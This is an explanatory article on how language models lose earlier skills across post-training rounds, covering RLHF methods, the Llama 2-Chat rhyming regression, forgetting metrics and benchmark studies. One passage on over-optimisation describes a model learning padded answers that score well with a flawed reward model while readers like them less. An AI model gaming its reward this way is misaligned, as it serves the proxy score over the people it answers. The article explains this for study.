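# Loss of earlier skills across successive rounds of language-model post-training

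## What does it mean for a model to lose a skill between training rounds?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first pretrain it by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is all the later training that turns it into an assistant.

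Post-training has several steps, and a later step usually changes the same weights that earlier steps set. A step can therefore make a model better at what it teaches but worse at something the model could already do. For example, the third RLHF version of Llama 2-Chat, an assistant Meta released in 2023, was worse at rhyming than earlier versions.

Engineers call such a loss a regression, a software term for a program getting worse after an update. In a language model, a regression is worse performance on a specified capability after a round, a stage or a version update than before it, whatever the cause. For example, a model may write duller fiction because its developers deliberately shortened its answers. Forgetting is a regression caused by training on something else, whether that training erased the skill or only made it harder to elicit. Training on a newer task can also improve performance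 on an older one, which researchers call backward transfer.

### The steps of post-training

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts from the recipe for InstructGPT, a model OpenAI described in 2022. OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning, then trained a reward model, then applied reinforcement learning. Most later pipelines extend or rearrange these steps.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains to reproduce given answers. The task is still next-token prediction, but developers usually count only the tokens of the assistant's answer towards the training error, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of an accompanying course. The model thus learns to respond to prompts rather than to write them. InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples for this step, while Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million.

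The next step builds a reward model. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit a second network to those choices. This network, commonly a language model with an extra output layer, gives each answer a single number r. The usual assumption is that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

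P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The score is a proxy for human judgement, and it can be wrong.

Developers then use the reward model to improve the assistant. The simplest way is rejection sampling fine-tuning. The current model generates perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developers fine-tune on the highest-scoring answer for each prompt with the same objective as in SFT. Reinforcement learning (RL) updates the model more frequently. The model generates a batch of answers, each answer receives a score, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable, and the updated model generates the next batch. This is called reinforcement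 learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scores come from a reward model fitted to human choices. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answers and supply the reward in place of the reward model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a fixed copy of the model.

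### Rounds and stages

A stage is one step of a pipeline with its own objective, such as SFT or reinforcement learning on code. A round is one pass of collecting data and training that yields a new model version by the same general method, and it can contain several stages. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes both repeated rounds and single sequences of stages. Meta ran six rounds for Llama 3, and in each it trained a reward model, sampled and filtered answers, ran SFT and then ran DPO. GLM-5, a model from February 2026, went through a single sequence of SFT, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on agentic tasks (those in which a model acts through tools over many steps), and then on general behaviour. A skill could disappear between Llama 3's fourth and fifth rounds, or between SFT and DPO within one round. In GLM-5, it could disappear between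 reasoning and agentic training. Many writers also use "multi-stage" for a process that repeats the same steps.

In a discussion of the 2024 recipes, Lambert's newsletter Interconnects gives two practical reasons for repeating the steps: annotation companies deliver preference data in batches, and several small training runs carry less risk than one large one. Repeating them also improves quality. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes this for coding data, where the improved model from each round generated better synthetic examples for the next.

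What it means to lose a skill depends on what carries over from one training round to the next. In some pipelines, the next round continues from the current weights, so new training can overwrite what those weights encoded. In others, developers return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and use the newest model mainly to produce or filter training data. An old skill then survives only if the new data mix still teaches it, so a regression may reflect a gap in the data rather than overwriting. In both cases, users see the new version do worse than the old one.

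By 2026 several laboratories were instead training separate specialist models for domains such as mathematics and coding, then combining them into one student model through on-policy distillation. The student generates its own answers, and a teacher model scores them token by token. This pipeline may produce fewer successive versions of a model, but combining the specialists is also a training stage, and the student may not acquire every skill they had.

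### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference, is the sudden and severe loss of what a neural network had learned when it trains on something new. The problem was known long before language models and is usually traced to a 1989 experiment by the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, which French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. They trained a small network on the 17 sums that add one to a single digit until it got all of them right, and then trained it on the 17 sums that add two. Accuracy on the old sums fell from 100 to 20 per cent within five passes over the new ones, to 1 per cent after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. This happened because a network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of numbers, its weights, which is also what lets it generalise. Training on the new sums moved the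 weights to values that suited those sums, and nothing kept them suitable for the old ones. A common countermeasure is replay, which mixes data from earlier rounds or stages into later training. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to language models in their survey of the field, *Continual Learning in Transition*, arguing that each round of post-training risks eroding what earlier rounds established.

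The addition network lost everything, but in language models "forgetting" also covers partial losses. A drop of a few points on one kind of task counts if later training caused it.

### Regression, alignment tax and over-optimisation

People often confuse a regression between rounds with the alignment tax, which compares an aligned model with its starting point, either the pretrained model or the model after SFT. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares the model after RLHF with the SFT baseline on reading comprehension, common-sense questions and translation. The paper treats the tax as a form of catastrophic forgetting, so the cause may well be the same as in a regression between rounds. The two measures can still disagree because they use different baselines.

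Suppose a model scores 70 on translation after SFT, 64 after its first round of RLHF and 66 after its second. The second round caused no regression, but the final model still has an alignment tax of four points relative to the SFT model. Now suppose the scores are 50, 70 and 65. The second round lowered the score by five points, but there is no alignment tax because the final model translates better than the SFT model. Anyone who compared only those two models would miss the five-point loss.

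Over-optimisation is a fault in the rewarded behaviour itself. For example, if annotators mildly favour thorough answers, the reward model may score long answers too highly. Further training against it can then produce padded answers that score increasingly well even as readers like them less. The model need not have forgotten anything for this to happen, because the problem is that the score no longer matches the judgement it was supposed to represent.

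A model can lose the ability to rhyme even when the reward model scores every training prompt correctly, if hardly any of those prompts ask for a poem. Fixing over-optimisation requires a better reward or less training against the existing one, whereas restoring a lost skill may require putting examples of that skill back in the training data. Both problems can occur in the same run.

### How far a model has moved

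The usual guard against over-optimisation is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Developers measure the movement with KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which expresses how far one model's output distribution lies from another's. For each possible output y, let p(y) be the probability under the new model and q(y) the probability under the reference model. The divergence is then:

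KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · ln(p(y)/q(y))

The KL divergence between two models is zero if they assign identical probabilities. For example, a line of verse might have only two possible last words. The reference model gives each word a probability of 50 per cent, and the new model gives them 90 and 10 per cent. The divergence is then 0.9 · ln(1.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.2), or about 0.37. Swapping the two models gives about 0.51, so KL divergence, unlike an everyday distance, depends on which model comes first.

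In the standard objective that Lambert gives, training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The larger β is, the less the model can move away from the reference model to increase reward. The divergence is averaged over the training prompts, so a low value does not guarantee that the model behaves as before on kinds of prompts missing from the training set.

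On-policy data are answers that the model being trained generates in its current state. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions, which here are possible answers. Answers from people, another model or an outdated version of the same model are off-policy. Reinforcement learning usually uses on-policy data, while SFT on human-written answers does not. Rejection sampling can fall in between, because the answers match the model when it generates them but match it less as fine-tuning changes the weights. Meta's process for Llama 3 also allowed sampling from whichever checkpoint was best at a particular capability, which might not be the model in training. Hou and colleagues link the distinction to forgetting, arguing that off-policy updates tend to move a model further from its initial behaviour.

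### What an average hides

A model's average score can rise while it loses things it could do. Take a test with 100 items. The old model gets 80 right and the new one 82, which looks like a modest improvement. Item by item, the results might be these:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old model right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Old model wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

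The new model gained twelve items and lost ten. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, a paper on image classifiers, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) use the term negative flips for test items that the old model answered correctly and the new one answers wrongly. The twelve gains are positive flips. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the total number of items, here 10 of 100, or 10 per cent. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so a two-point gain could come from two gains and no losses, or from twenty gains and eighteen losses.

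The negative flip rate cannot exceed the new model's error rate, which makes it hard to compare models with different error rates. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore also divides the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate. In the example, 10 of the new model's 18 errors, or 56 per cent, are ones that the old model did not make. Yan and colleagues instead divide the number of negative flips by the number expected if the new model's errors were independent of the old model's results. In that case, about 14.4 of the 18 errors would fall on the 80 items the old model had answered correctly, and the actual 10 are 69 per cent of that. Such measures were first used for other kinds of model, but *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) notes that researchers now also use negative flips for language-model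 version updates and preference alignment.

A negative flip is not by itself evidence of forgetting. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights can reach the same accuracy but make errors on different items. Many language models also choose tokens partly at random, so the same model may pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Ten flips scattered over ten subjects could be mostly due to these two sources of variation.

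The model may have lost a skill if the lost items are concentrated in one type of task. Suppose 12 of the 100 items ask for rhyming verse, the old model got 11 of them right, and all ten lost items are among those 11. The new model then gets only one of the 12 rhyming items right, but its overall score is still 82.

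## What happened to rhyming in Llama 2?

Meta released Llama 2-Chat in July 2023 with a long technical paper, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). The paper discusses the loss of rhyming ability in two short paragraphs, as part of its account of how Meta trained successive versions of the assistant. It describes the training in enough detail to suggest how the loss could have happened, but reports no measurement of it.

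### Five versions of one assistant

Meta began with supervised fine-tuning, for which it collected 27,540 examples from its annotators. The paper includes two of them, one of which is a poem for memorising the first ten chemical elements, written in rhyming couplets ("one" with "fun", "charge" with "large"). The fine-tuning data therefore contained some rhyming verse, though Meta has not said how much.

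Annotators then wrote prompts and chose between pairs of answers. Their choices arrived in weekly batches and eventually totalled more than 1.4 million comparisons. As the batches arrived, Meta trained better reward models, collected more prompts and trained new versions of the assistant, called RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Until V4, Meta used only rejection sampling fine-tuning. After that it added proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO cannot have caused the rhyming loss, which had already appeared in V3.

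Meta drew the candidate answers for rejection sampling from the latest version of its largest model, which had 70 billion weights, and scored them with the best reward model available at the time. Louis Martin, the paper's second author, wrote in a Hugging Face discussion of *Llama 2* that Meta sampled answers to the whole set of prompts from a single checkpoint and then fine-tuned once on the best ones. He said the set included every prompt from the reward-model data.

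At this step, Meta fine-tuned the smaller Llama 2-Chat models on the large model's selected answers rather than their own, so any shortage of good rhymes in those answers would probably have affected the smaller models too. Touvron and colleagues left the study of this transfer's effects for future work.

### The selection rule and the loss

Up to V3, Meta chose training answers only from those generated in the preceding iteration. It trained V3, for example, only on answers from V2. Taken literally, that excludes both the answers used to train V1 and the human-written SFT examples, including the poem about the elements.

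Under this rule, V3 could learn rhyming from its training data only if V2 still wrote good rhymes and the reward model ranked them above the other answers to the same prompt. If either condition failed, V3 trained on weaker verse, and V3's answers would in turn have been the only material for V4. (How selection by one score can thin out a skill is the subject of a later section.)

Interconnects argued in 2024 that training on model-generated text degrades a model only in a contrived setting, where developers throw away the original data after generating new data. Meta's early rule partly resembled that setting because each round discarded the previous round's answers, but a reward model filtered the new answers, and people kept supplying new prompts and preferences.

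Touvron and colleagues report that the method "led to a regression in some capabilities" even though the models improved overall. Their only example is that V3 "struggled more than previous versions to compose rhyming lines in poems". They found this through qualitative analysis, which presumably means people read and compared the models' poems. They do not say how many poems they read, who judged them or how often V3 failed.

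It is also unclear when the decline began. V3 was worse at rhyming than the versions before it, but V2 may already have been worse than V1. The description fits a steady decline over several rounds and a sudden drop in V3 equally well.

The paper mentions the loss as a reason to study forgetting and cites earlier research on the subject. Forgetting is a plausible explanation, but Meta reports no experiment that isolates the cause, and other changes might have contributed. For instance, Meta's red team (people who try to provoke harmful answers) found that asking early models for a song, story or poem reliably produced unsafe content. Meta used data from these exercises in later training, which could have changed how the assistant handled poetry in general. This is only a conjecture, and the paper does not make the connection.

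### The repair

After V3, Meta began including top-scoring answers from all earlier iterations, such as those used for V1 and V2. Touvron and colleagues say this considerably improved performance and fixed the problems they had noticed, but they published no figures for either the loss or the repair.

The Llama 2 paper also does not specify how the old answers entered the training set. Meta may have pooled old and new answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. A well-rhymed poem from V1 would then have had to outscore V3's poem on the current reward model, and it could have lost if rhyme added little to the score. Alternatively, Meta may have added the earlier winners alongside the new ones, which would have kept the old poems in the training data however the newest reward model scored them. This second method is closer to ordinary replay. A later section examines how well replay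 works in general.

At about the same time, Meta also collected new preference data and improved its reward models. After V3, it applied Ghost Attention, a fine-tuning method that helps the assistant keep following an instruction over many turns of a conversation, and later it added PPO. To isolate the effect of the selection rule, Meta would have had to train two copies of V4 that differed only in whether they used old answers, but it reports no such comparison.

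The case is good evidence that a team that knew its models well saw a skill get worse while general performance improved, and was satisfied with the result after bringing back older answers. It is much weaker evidence that the selection rule caused the loss, and it doesn't show how common or how large such losses are.

### The comparison with game-playing agents

Touvron and colleagues compare their repair to two projects from 2019 that trained agents to play StarCraft, a strategy game in which players build and command armies. In one, *Growing Up Together*, Synnaeve, Gehring and colleagues trained a population of agents that learned by playing against each other. After a fixed number of updates, the researchers saved a checkpoint of each agent and matched it against archived checkpoints from earlier in training. They ranked all the checkpoints by their results and replaced weak agents with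 new ones started from earlier checkpoints. The archive had limited space, so the lowest-ranked checkpoints were left out of later evaluations.

The other project was AlphaStar, by Vinyals and colleagues, which reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II. Synnaeve and colleagues note that it used prioritised fictitious self-play to keep the agents improving. An agent plays against a mix of past versions and more often faces those it finds hard to beat. Playing past versions helps because an agent that trains only against its newest rivals can forget how to counter an older strategy.

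All three projects kept using material from older versions after newer ones had appeared, but they differ in how a lost skill would show up. An agent that can no longer stop an early attack will lose games to an old checkpoint that uses it, and its ranking will fall. In Llama 2, the old versions only supplied answers to imitate, so a loss of rhyming would go undetected unless the reward model's scores reflected it or a human reader noticed it.

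### Did each version start afresh?

Whether the loss involved overwriting depends partly on which weights Meta started from when it trained V3. The paper's clearest remark on this is in a passage about temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. Touvron and colleagues found that the best temperature for generating candidate answers changed during RLHF. They add that this shift happens over a constant number of steps for each model, "always starting from the base model on each new RLHF version".

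The remark most naturally means that Meta trained every version from the same starting model. The paper usually uses "base model" for the pretrained model, but here it could also mean the model after SFT. The remark might even apply only to the temperature measurements, not to the training of the released versions.

Martin's reply in the *Llama 2* discussion suggests instead that V3 continued from V2's weights. He wrote that Meta sampled answers from a checkpoint and then would "finetune the checkpoint once" on the best of them. However, he was answering a question about whether Meta updated the model after each batch or after sampling the whole dataset, so he may not have meant to specify which weights each version started from. The two statements conflict if both are taken literally, and the published record does not show which is right.

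If Meta did restart each time, V3's training could not have overwritten anything V2 had learned. The loss would have come from the training data, with V2's selected answers teaching rhyme less well than the answers used to train V2. Fine-tuning could still have weakened rhyming that the base model had learned in pretraining, but that was also true for V2.

If V3 instead continued from V2, its training may have overwritten part of the skill, and the data lacked the good rhymes needed to restore it. The success of the repair does not show which account is right, because adding older and better poems to the training set should help in both cases.

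### Why Meta's checks could miss rhyme

Meta checked for regressions by including answers from both the new model and the previous one when it collected the next batch of preferences. Annotators were already comparing pairs of answers, so their choices also showed which version they preferred on new prompts, without extra annotation work.

The win rate from annotators' preferences is a reasonable test of overall quality, but it depends on what annotators ask. Suppose 1 per cent of prompts ask for rhyming verse. If annotators prefer the new model on 55 per cent of the other prompts but never on the rhyming ones, its win rate is still about 54.5 per cent. Meta has not published the actual share of rhyming prompts. Finding the problem would have required separate results for poetry, with enough poems to tell a real loss from chance.

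Meta's progress charts had a similar weakness. They showed how often successive versions beat ChatGPT on 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts, judged first by Meta's reward models and then by OpenAI's GPT-4. If 1 per cent of the helpfulness prompts had asked for rhymes, that would have been about six prompts. The charts also compared each version with ChatGPT, not with its predecessor, so a version could lose a skill and still score higher. When scored by Meta's reward models, Llama 2-Chat overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3, the version that had become worse at rhyming.

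Another problem was that reward models were used both to select training answers and to evaluate the results, so one that undervalued rhyme during selection would probably do so again in the evaluation. The final helpfulness reward model matched annotators' preferences on 63.2 per cent of the pairs in Meta's helpfulness test set. The match was 80.7 per cent where annotators had rated one answer significantly better, and 54.7 per cent where they saw almost no difference. These figures cover all kinds of prompt, so they do not show how well the model scored poems. Meta also tracked scores from a more general reward model trained on public data and saw no divergence from human preferences, but that average can also hide a divergence in a small category of prompts.

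Human evaluation of the major versions covered more than 4,000 prompts, with three raters for each. The published results compare Llama 2-Chat with other developers' models, not with its earlier versions. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts did not cover real-world use and included no coding or reasoning tasks.

The Llama 2 paper includes one test that involved poems, as part of its work on temperature. Researchers gave models ten creative instructions, such as "Write a poem", and ten factual ones, drew 25 answers to each at a range of temperatures, and measured how much the wording of the answers overlapped. RLHF made answers to factual questions more alike but preserved more variety in the creative ones. The test doesn't measure rhyme, since 25 unrhymed poems can differ from one another as much as 25 that rhyme.

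## How much do models forget when they are fine-tuned in sequence?

Meta published no figures for the loss of rhyming, so an estimate of how much models forget has to come from two other kinds of study, which at first seem to disagree. In 2023, researchers fine-tuned small open models on one narrow task after another and measured severe losses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared released models with the checkpoints their developers had started from and found that most had lost far less.

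### One narrow task after another

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, trained models with 1 to 7 billion weights on five writing tasks in a fixed order. The tasks were to simplify text, reply to someone describing an emotional experience, write the question that a passage answers, explain how two sentences relate, and write headlines that met set conditions. Each round of training used data from only one task. After each round, the researchers tested the models on skills outside the five tasks, using MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects), six reasoning tests, and school-level reading comprehension questions.

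The largest model, BLOOMZ-7.1B, fell from an average score of 33.1 to 25.6 per cent on MMLU, from 59.2 to 49.2 on reasoning and from 48.8 to 33.1 on reading comprehension. Luo and colleagues express forgetting as a percentage of the starting score and average it over all five points in the sequence, which gives 18, 14 and 27 per cent respectively. That average understates the final loss because it includes the early checkpoints. Reading comprehension, for example, ended about 32 per cent below its starting score.

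Measured forgetting on MMLU also rose with model size, from 9.5 per cent in the 1.1-billion-weight model to 18.4 per cent in the 7.1-billion one, but this may be because the larger model started with a higher score, as Luo and colleagues suggest. The small model's score fell from 27.2 to 23.8 per cent and the large one's from 33.1 to 25.6. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing earns 25 per cent, and both models finished at about that level.

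Earlier training on varied instructions seemed to reduce forgetting. After fine-tuning on five tasks in sequence, the pretrained model LLaMA-7B fell from 37.3 to 24.1 per cent on MMLU. Alpaca, which is LLaMA-7B already fine-tuned on 52,000 general instructions, fell from 39.3 to 29.9 per cent after the same five tasks.

In *TRACE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment on five models that were already chat assistants, including two sizes of Llama 2-Chat. They fine-tuned each model, with 7 or 13 billion weights, on eight tasks in sequence, using 5,000 examples per task. In the first of the two orders that *Analytic Subspace Routing* (2025) lists for this benchmark, the tasks are judging the stance of Chinese social-media posts, classifying statements from the US central bank as hawkish or dovish, summarising city council meetings, completing Python code, answering school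 science questions, solving two sets of arithmetic problems and simplifying German news articles.

On the eight tasks themselves, ordinary fine-tuning cost the models between 6 and 15 points on average from the moment they learned a task to the end of the sequence. The losses outside the eight tasks were more uneven:

| Test | Llama 2-Chat 7B, before and after | Llama 2-Chat 13B, before and after |
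|---|---:|---:|
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 26.1 → 3.5 | 43.1 → 2.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 40.2 → 30.1 | 49.7 → 19.5 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 46.6 → 46.4 | 54.6 → 41.9 |
| TyDiQA (questions in 11 languages) | 23.5 → 33.2 | 27.7 → 32.3 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 70.6 → 77.9 | 81.5 → 82.1 |
| PIQA (common sense) | 76.2 → 76.5 | 78.2 → 77.2 |

The abstract of *TRACE* gives the 13B model's starting score on GSM8K as 28.8 per cent rather than 43.1, but the final score is the same. The 7B model's average score over the six tests fell by only 2.6 points, although it could no longer solve most of the mathematics problems it had solved before.

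The models probably had not forgotten how to do arithmetic. GSM8K problems take several steps, and a model usually needs to write them out. The two arithmetic sets in the training sequence have bare numbers as answers, so training on them teaches a model to skip the working. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning scores rose during the sequence after training on the science questions, whose answers include an explanation, and fell after the other tasks. They then had GPT-4 write out the reasoning for the training answers. Models trained on this version scored 12.7 points higher on GSM8K than models fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

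Wang and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare the fine-tuned Llama models with the originals, and the fine-tuned models came out clearly worse at following instructions. According to Harmon and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the declines after TRACE training came mainly from a loss of instruction-following ability. Scoring can add to the measured declines because, according to *SAE-FD* (2026), TRACE marks its classification and arithmetic tasks by exact match with the reference answer, so a correct answer in the wrong form counts as an error. Hou and colleagues cite another study, discussed in a later section, that found part of the measured loss was recoverable.

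### Counting losses item by item

Harmon and colleagues track changes on individual test items, because remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They measure forgetting (F) as the negative flip rate, the share of items that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer (BT) as the positive flip rate, the share that go from wrong to right.

Lucky guesses distort both. Two models that guess at random on yes-or-no questions will show an F of 25 per cent, because the first model gets half the questions right and the second gets half of those wrong. Harmon and colleagues therefore estimate how many flips chance would produce and subtract them.

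They assume that a model either knows the answer to a question or picks at random among its k options. Write a for the model's accuracy and x for the share of questions it gets right by luck. Every wrong answer must then be a failed guess. A guess fails with probability (k − 1)/k, so for every k − 1 failed guesses there should be one lucky one:

x = (1 − a)/(k − 1)

For luck alone to cause a loss, the model must guess correctly before training and be wrong afterwards. If a_pre and a_post are the accuracies before and after, and the two events are independent, the expected share of such items is:

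F_chance = ((1 − a_pre)/(k − 1)) × (1 − a_post)

The corrected measure is F minus F_chance, or zero if that is negative. The correction for BT works in the same way.

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80 to 70 per cent and the model gains no items, so F is 10 per cent. Before training, the model got 20 per cent of the questions wrong, so it should have got about 6.7 per cent right by guessing. Multiplying that by the later error rate of 30 per cent gives an F_chance of 2 per cent and a corrected loss of 8 per cent. Harmon and colleagues use the same example but print a corrected loss of "about 6%", not the 8 per cent their formula gives, in both the first version (October 2025) and the 2026 ICLR conference version.

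The same reasoning gives an upper limit on forgetting, because a model can forget only what it knew. At 80 per cent accuracy on four-option questions, the model knows the answers to an estimated 73.3 per cent of them, so it can forget at most that share.

The correction is probably too small, though. It multiplies the lucky guesses by the model's overall error rate, but a guess among four options should be wrong three times in four. Suppose a model scores 80 per cent and is tested again, unchanged, with fresh guesses. Lucky guesses made up 6.7 per cent of all items the first time, and the model should now get three quarters of those wrong, or 5 per cent of all items. The formula subtracts only 1.3 per cent and counts the remaining 3.7 per cent as forgetting.

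Real models do not guess afresh each time, so the error is usually smaller than that. INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model that Harmon and colleagues suspect barely differs from its starting point, has a corrected F of 1.3 per cent and a BT of 1.4. Differences of about a point therefore mean little. The margin may be wider for pairs of models that resemble each other less.

### What released models had lost

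Harmon and colleagues applied these measures to about 30 combinations of model and training. The models had 3 to 32 billion weights, and most belong to Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, or were built on it. The tests came from 12 public multiple-choice benchmarks, which the researchers divided into almost 100 subjects, then grouped the subjects into nine categories. The models reasoned in writing before answering with a letter.

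The study covers four kinds of training. Continued pretraining, which comes before post-training, trains a general model on more text from one field, such as code. Instruction tuning turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The other two kinds are both reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems at length. One starts from a pretrained (base) model and the other from a model that has already had instruction tuning (an instruct model). The figures below are percentages of all items, corrected for guessing.

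| Training | Resulting model | Forgotten (F) | Gained (BT) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Continued pretraining | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct, 3B to 32B | 6.7–8.5 | 8.2–11.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder Instruct, 3B to 32B | 8.4–13.0 | 7.4–9.3 |
| | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ 32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
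| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill, three models, 7B to 32B | 6.0–9.3 | 10.0–15.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math Instruct 7B | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning, from an instruct model, little data | s1.1, 7B to 32B | 3.9–7.7 | 6.2–9.1 |
| | LIMO, two versions, 32B | 2.6–3.0 | 5.8–6.2 |
| Reasoning, from an instruct model, much data | INTELLECT-2 32B | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| | OpenThinker, three versions, 7B and 32B | 2.9–12.6 | 5.3–9.7 |
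| | Nemotron Code Reasoning, 7B and 14B | 14.9–17.7 | 5.8–6.7 |
| | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low below 10 per cent, moderate from 10 to 20 and high above 20, so most of these results are low. The labels are generous because they are based on a percentage of all items, not just those the model knew at the start. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct forgot 8.2 per cent of all items, but the base model had known only 58.6 per cent, so it lost about a seventh of what it knew. It also gained 11.0 per cent, and its average score went up.

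The gains are largest in mathematics. The two smaller DeepSeek models, which were trained on the written reasoning of the much larger R1, gained about 35 per cent of the mathematics items and forgot 2 to 3 per cent. Some of that gain comes from better access to existing knowledge, since base models often need careful prompting to show what they can do.

Larger models usually forgot less. In the s1.1 family, F fell from 7.7 per cent at 7 billion weights to 3.9 at 32 billion. This trend was almost absent in continued pretraining on code. According to the paper's text, gains from instruction tuning grow with size, but its tables show them shrinking, from 10.5 per cent in the smallest general Qwen model to 8.2 in the largest.

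For reasoning training on large datasets, the researchers found no single factor that explained why some models forgot more than others, though the content of the data may have contributed. OpenThinker3-7B and the 7B Nemotron model both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. OpenThinker3, which trained on a broad mixture, forgot 8.4 per cent, while Nemotron, which trained on code, forgot 17.7 per cent. OpenMath2, which trained on mathematics, forgot the most. The study lists it among the models that started from an instruct model, but the ceilings given for it are those of the Llama 3.1 base model, so the study may have compared it with the base model instead. The study groups SFT and reinforcement learning together because their effects were similar. A later section returns to this question.

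Harmon and colleagues also tried to repair the losses by averaging a model's weights with those of its starting checkpoint. This slightly improved one OpenThinker model but made another repeat words without reaching an answer.

The models' answers showed that format was a problem here too. The Nemotron models sometimes buried the answer in Python code, or gave a number where the question asked for a letter. Qwen2.5-Math Instruct, the other model with very high forgetting, often ignored the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages. The Coder models appeared to forget a great deal in a chat format, but much less when the prompt included worked examples. The worst figures in the table therefore partly measure how well the models still follow instructions, as in TRACE.

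### Culture and knowledge

Losses varied by category. Harmon and colleagues single out two categories, "culture" and "knowledge". After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B had forgotten 25.3 per cent of the culture items and 20.6 per cent of the knowledge items, compared with 5.9 per cent in science and technology. QwQ forgot 15.7 per cent in culture and 1.5 per cent in mathematics.

These category names are broader than the tasks they cover. Culture consists of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one about sports and one about recommending films. Knowledge combines two MMLU subjects (global facts and a miscellaneous set) with a reading comprehension test and an object-counting task. Another 19 MMLU subjects, including history, geography, law and world religions, are in a separate liberal arts category, where Llama 3.1 forgot 7.6 per cent and QwQ forgot 3.1 per cent. If post-training eroded factual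 knowledge in general, the loss should appear there as well.

The prompts may also explain some of the gap. Prompts for base models included worked examples, which those models need to follow the format, while prompts for instruct models did not. Comparing a base model with its successor therefore changes the prompt as well as the weights. Among the 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, forgetting in culture was 15 to 19 per cent when the type of prompt changed and about 9 per cent or less when it stayed the same. The training also differed, so this is only suggestive, but the culture result needs to be repeated with more tasks and matched prompts before anyone relies heavily on it.

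### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the units used. BLOOMZ-7.1B lost 7.5 points on MMLU, a figure close to the 8.2 per cent that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct forgot. After correction for guessing, though, the share of questions BLOOMZ knew fell from about 10.8 per cent to 0.8 per cent, so it lost nearly everything the test could detect. Qwen kept about six sevenths of what it knew and also learned more.

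The training data probably matter most. The early experiments gave a model thousands of examples of one task without mixing in any others. Developers of general assistants mix many kinds of data, and Luo and colleagues found that even limited mixing helped. LLaMA-7B's score on the humanities part of MMLU fell from 34.7 to 26.8 per cent in the original sequence, but only to 30.0 when they added 10,000 general instructions.

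The effect of model size is harder to judge. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models under controlled conditions and found that larger ones forgot less when all had reached the same level in pretraining. This supports the newer study, which tested models with up to 32 billion weights. Marek and colleagues also found that a model of fixed size forgets more the longer it was pretrained, because it has less spare capacity for anything new. Developers now pretrain small models on far more text than before, so these models should forget more. High learning rates (large adjustments to the weights at each step) also increased forgetting, and neither Luo nor Harmon and colleagues isolated that effect.

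Harmon and colleagues could also test only released models. A developer who notices a bad regression can change the data or abandon the run, as Meta changed its selection rule after V3, so released models probably show less forgetting than post-training causes when nobody intervenes. Even so, Phan, Yang and colleagues found in *Beyond Reasoning Gains* that open-source reasoning models had got worse at core capabilities such as perception. They warn that long reinforcement learning runs risk such losses without measures to limit them.

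Finally, the two bodies of work test different things. The steepest fall in TRACE was on problems that require written working, while all 12 of Harmon and colleagues' benchmarks are multiple-choice. Harmon and colleagues also designed their study to measure what happens to knowledge from pretraining, so it provides little evidence about skills that one round of post-training teaches and the next weakens. It would not have detected Llama 2-Chat's trouble with rhyme. It would also have missed most changes in a model's default behaviour or in its compliance with a required protocol, both of which *CapTrack* (2026) counts as forgetting.

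## Why does training on one reward weaken behaviour it does not measure?

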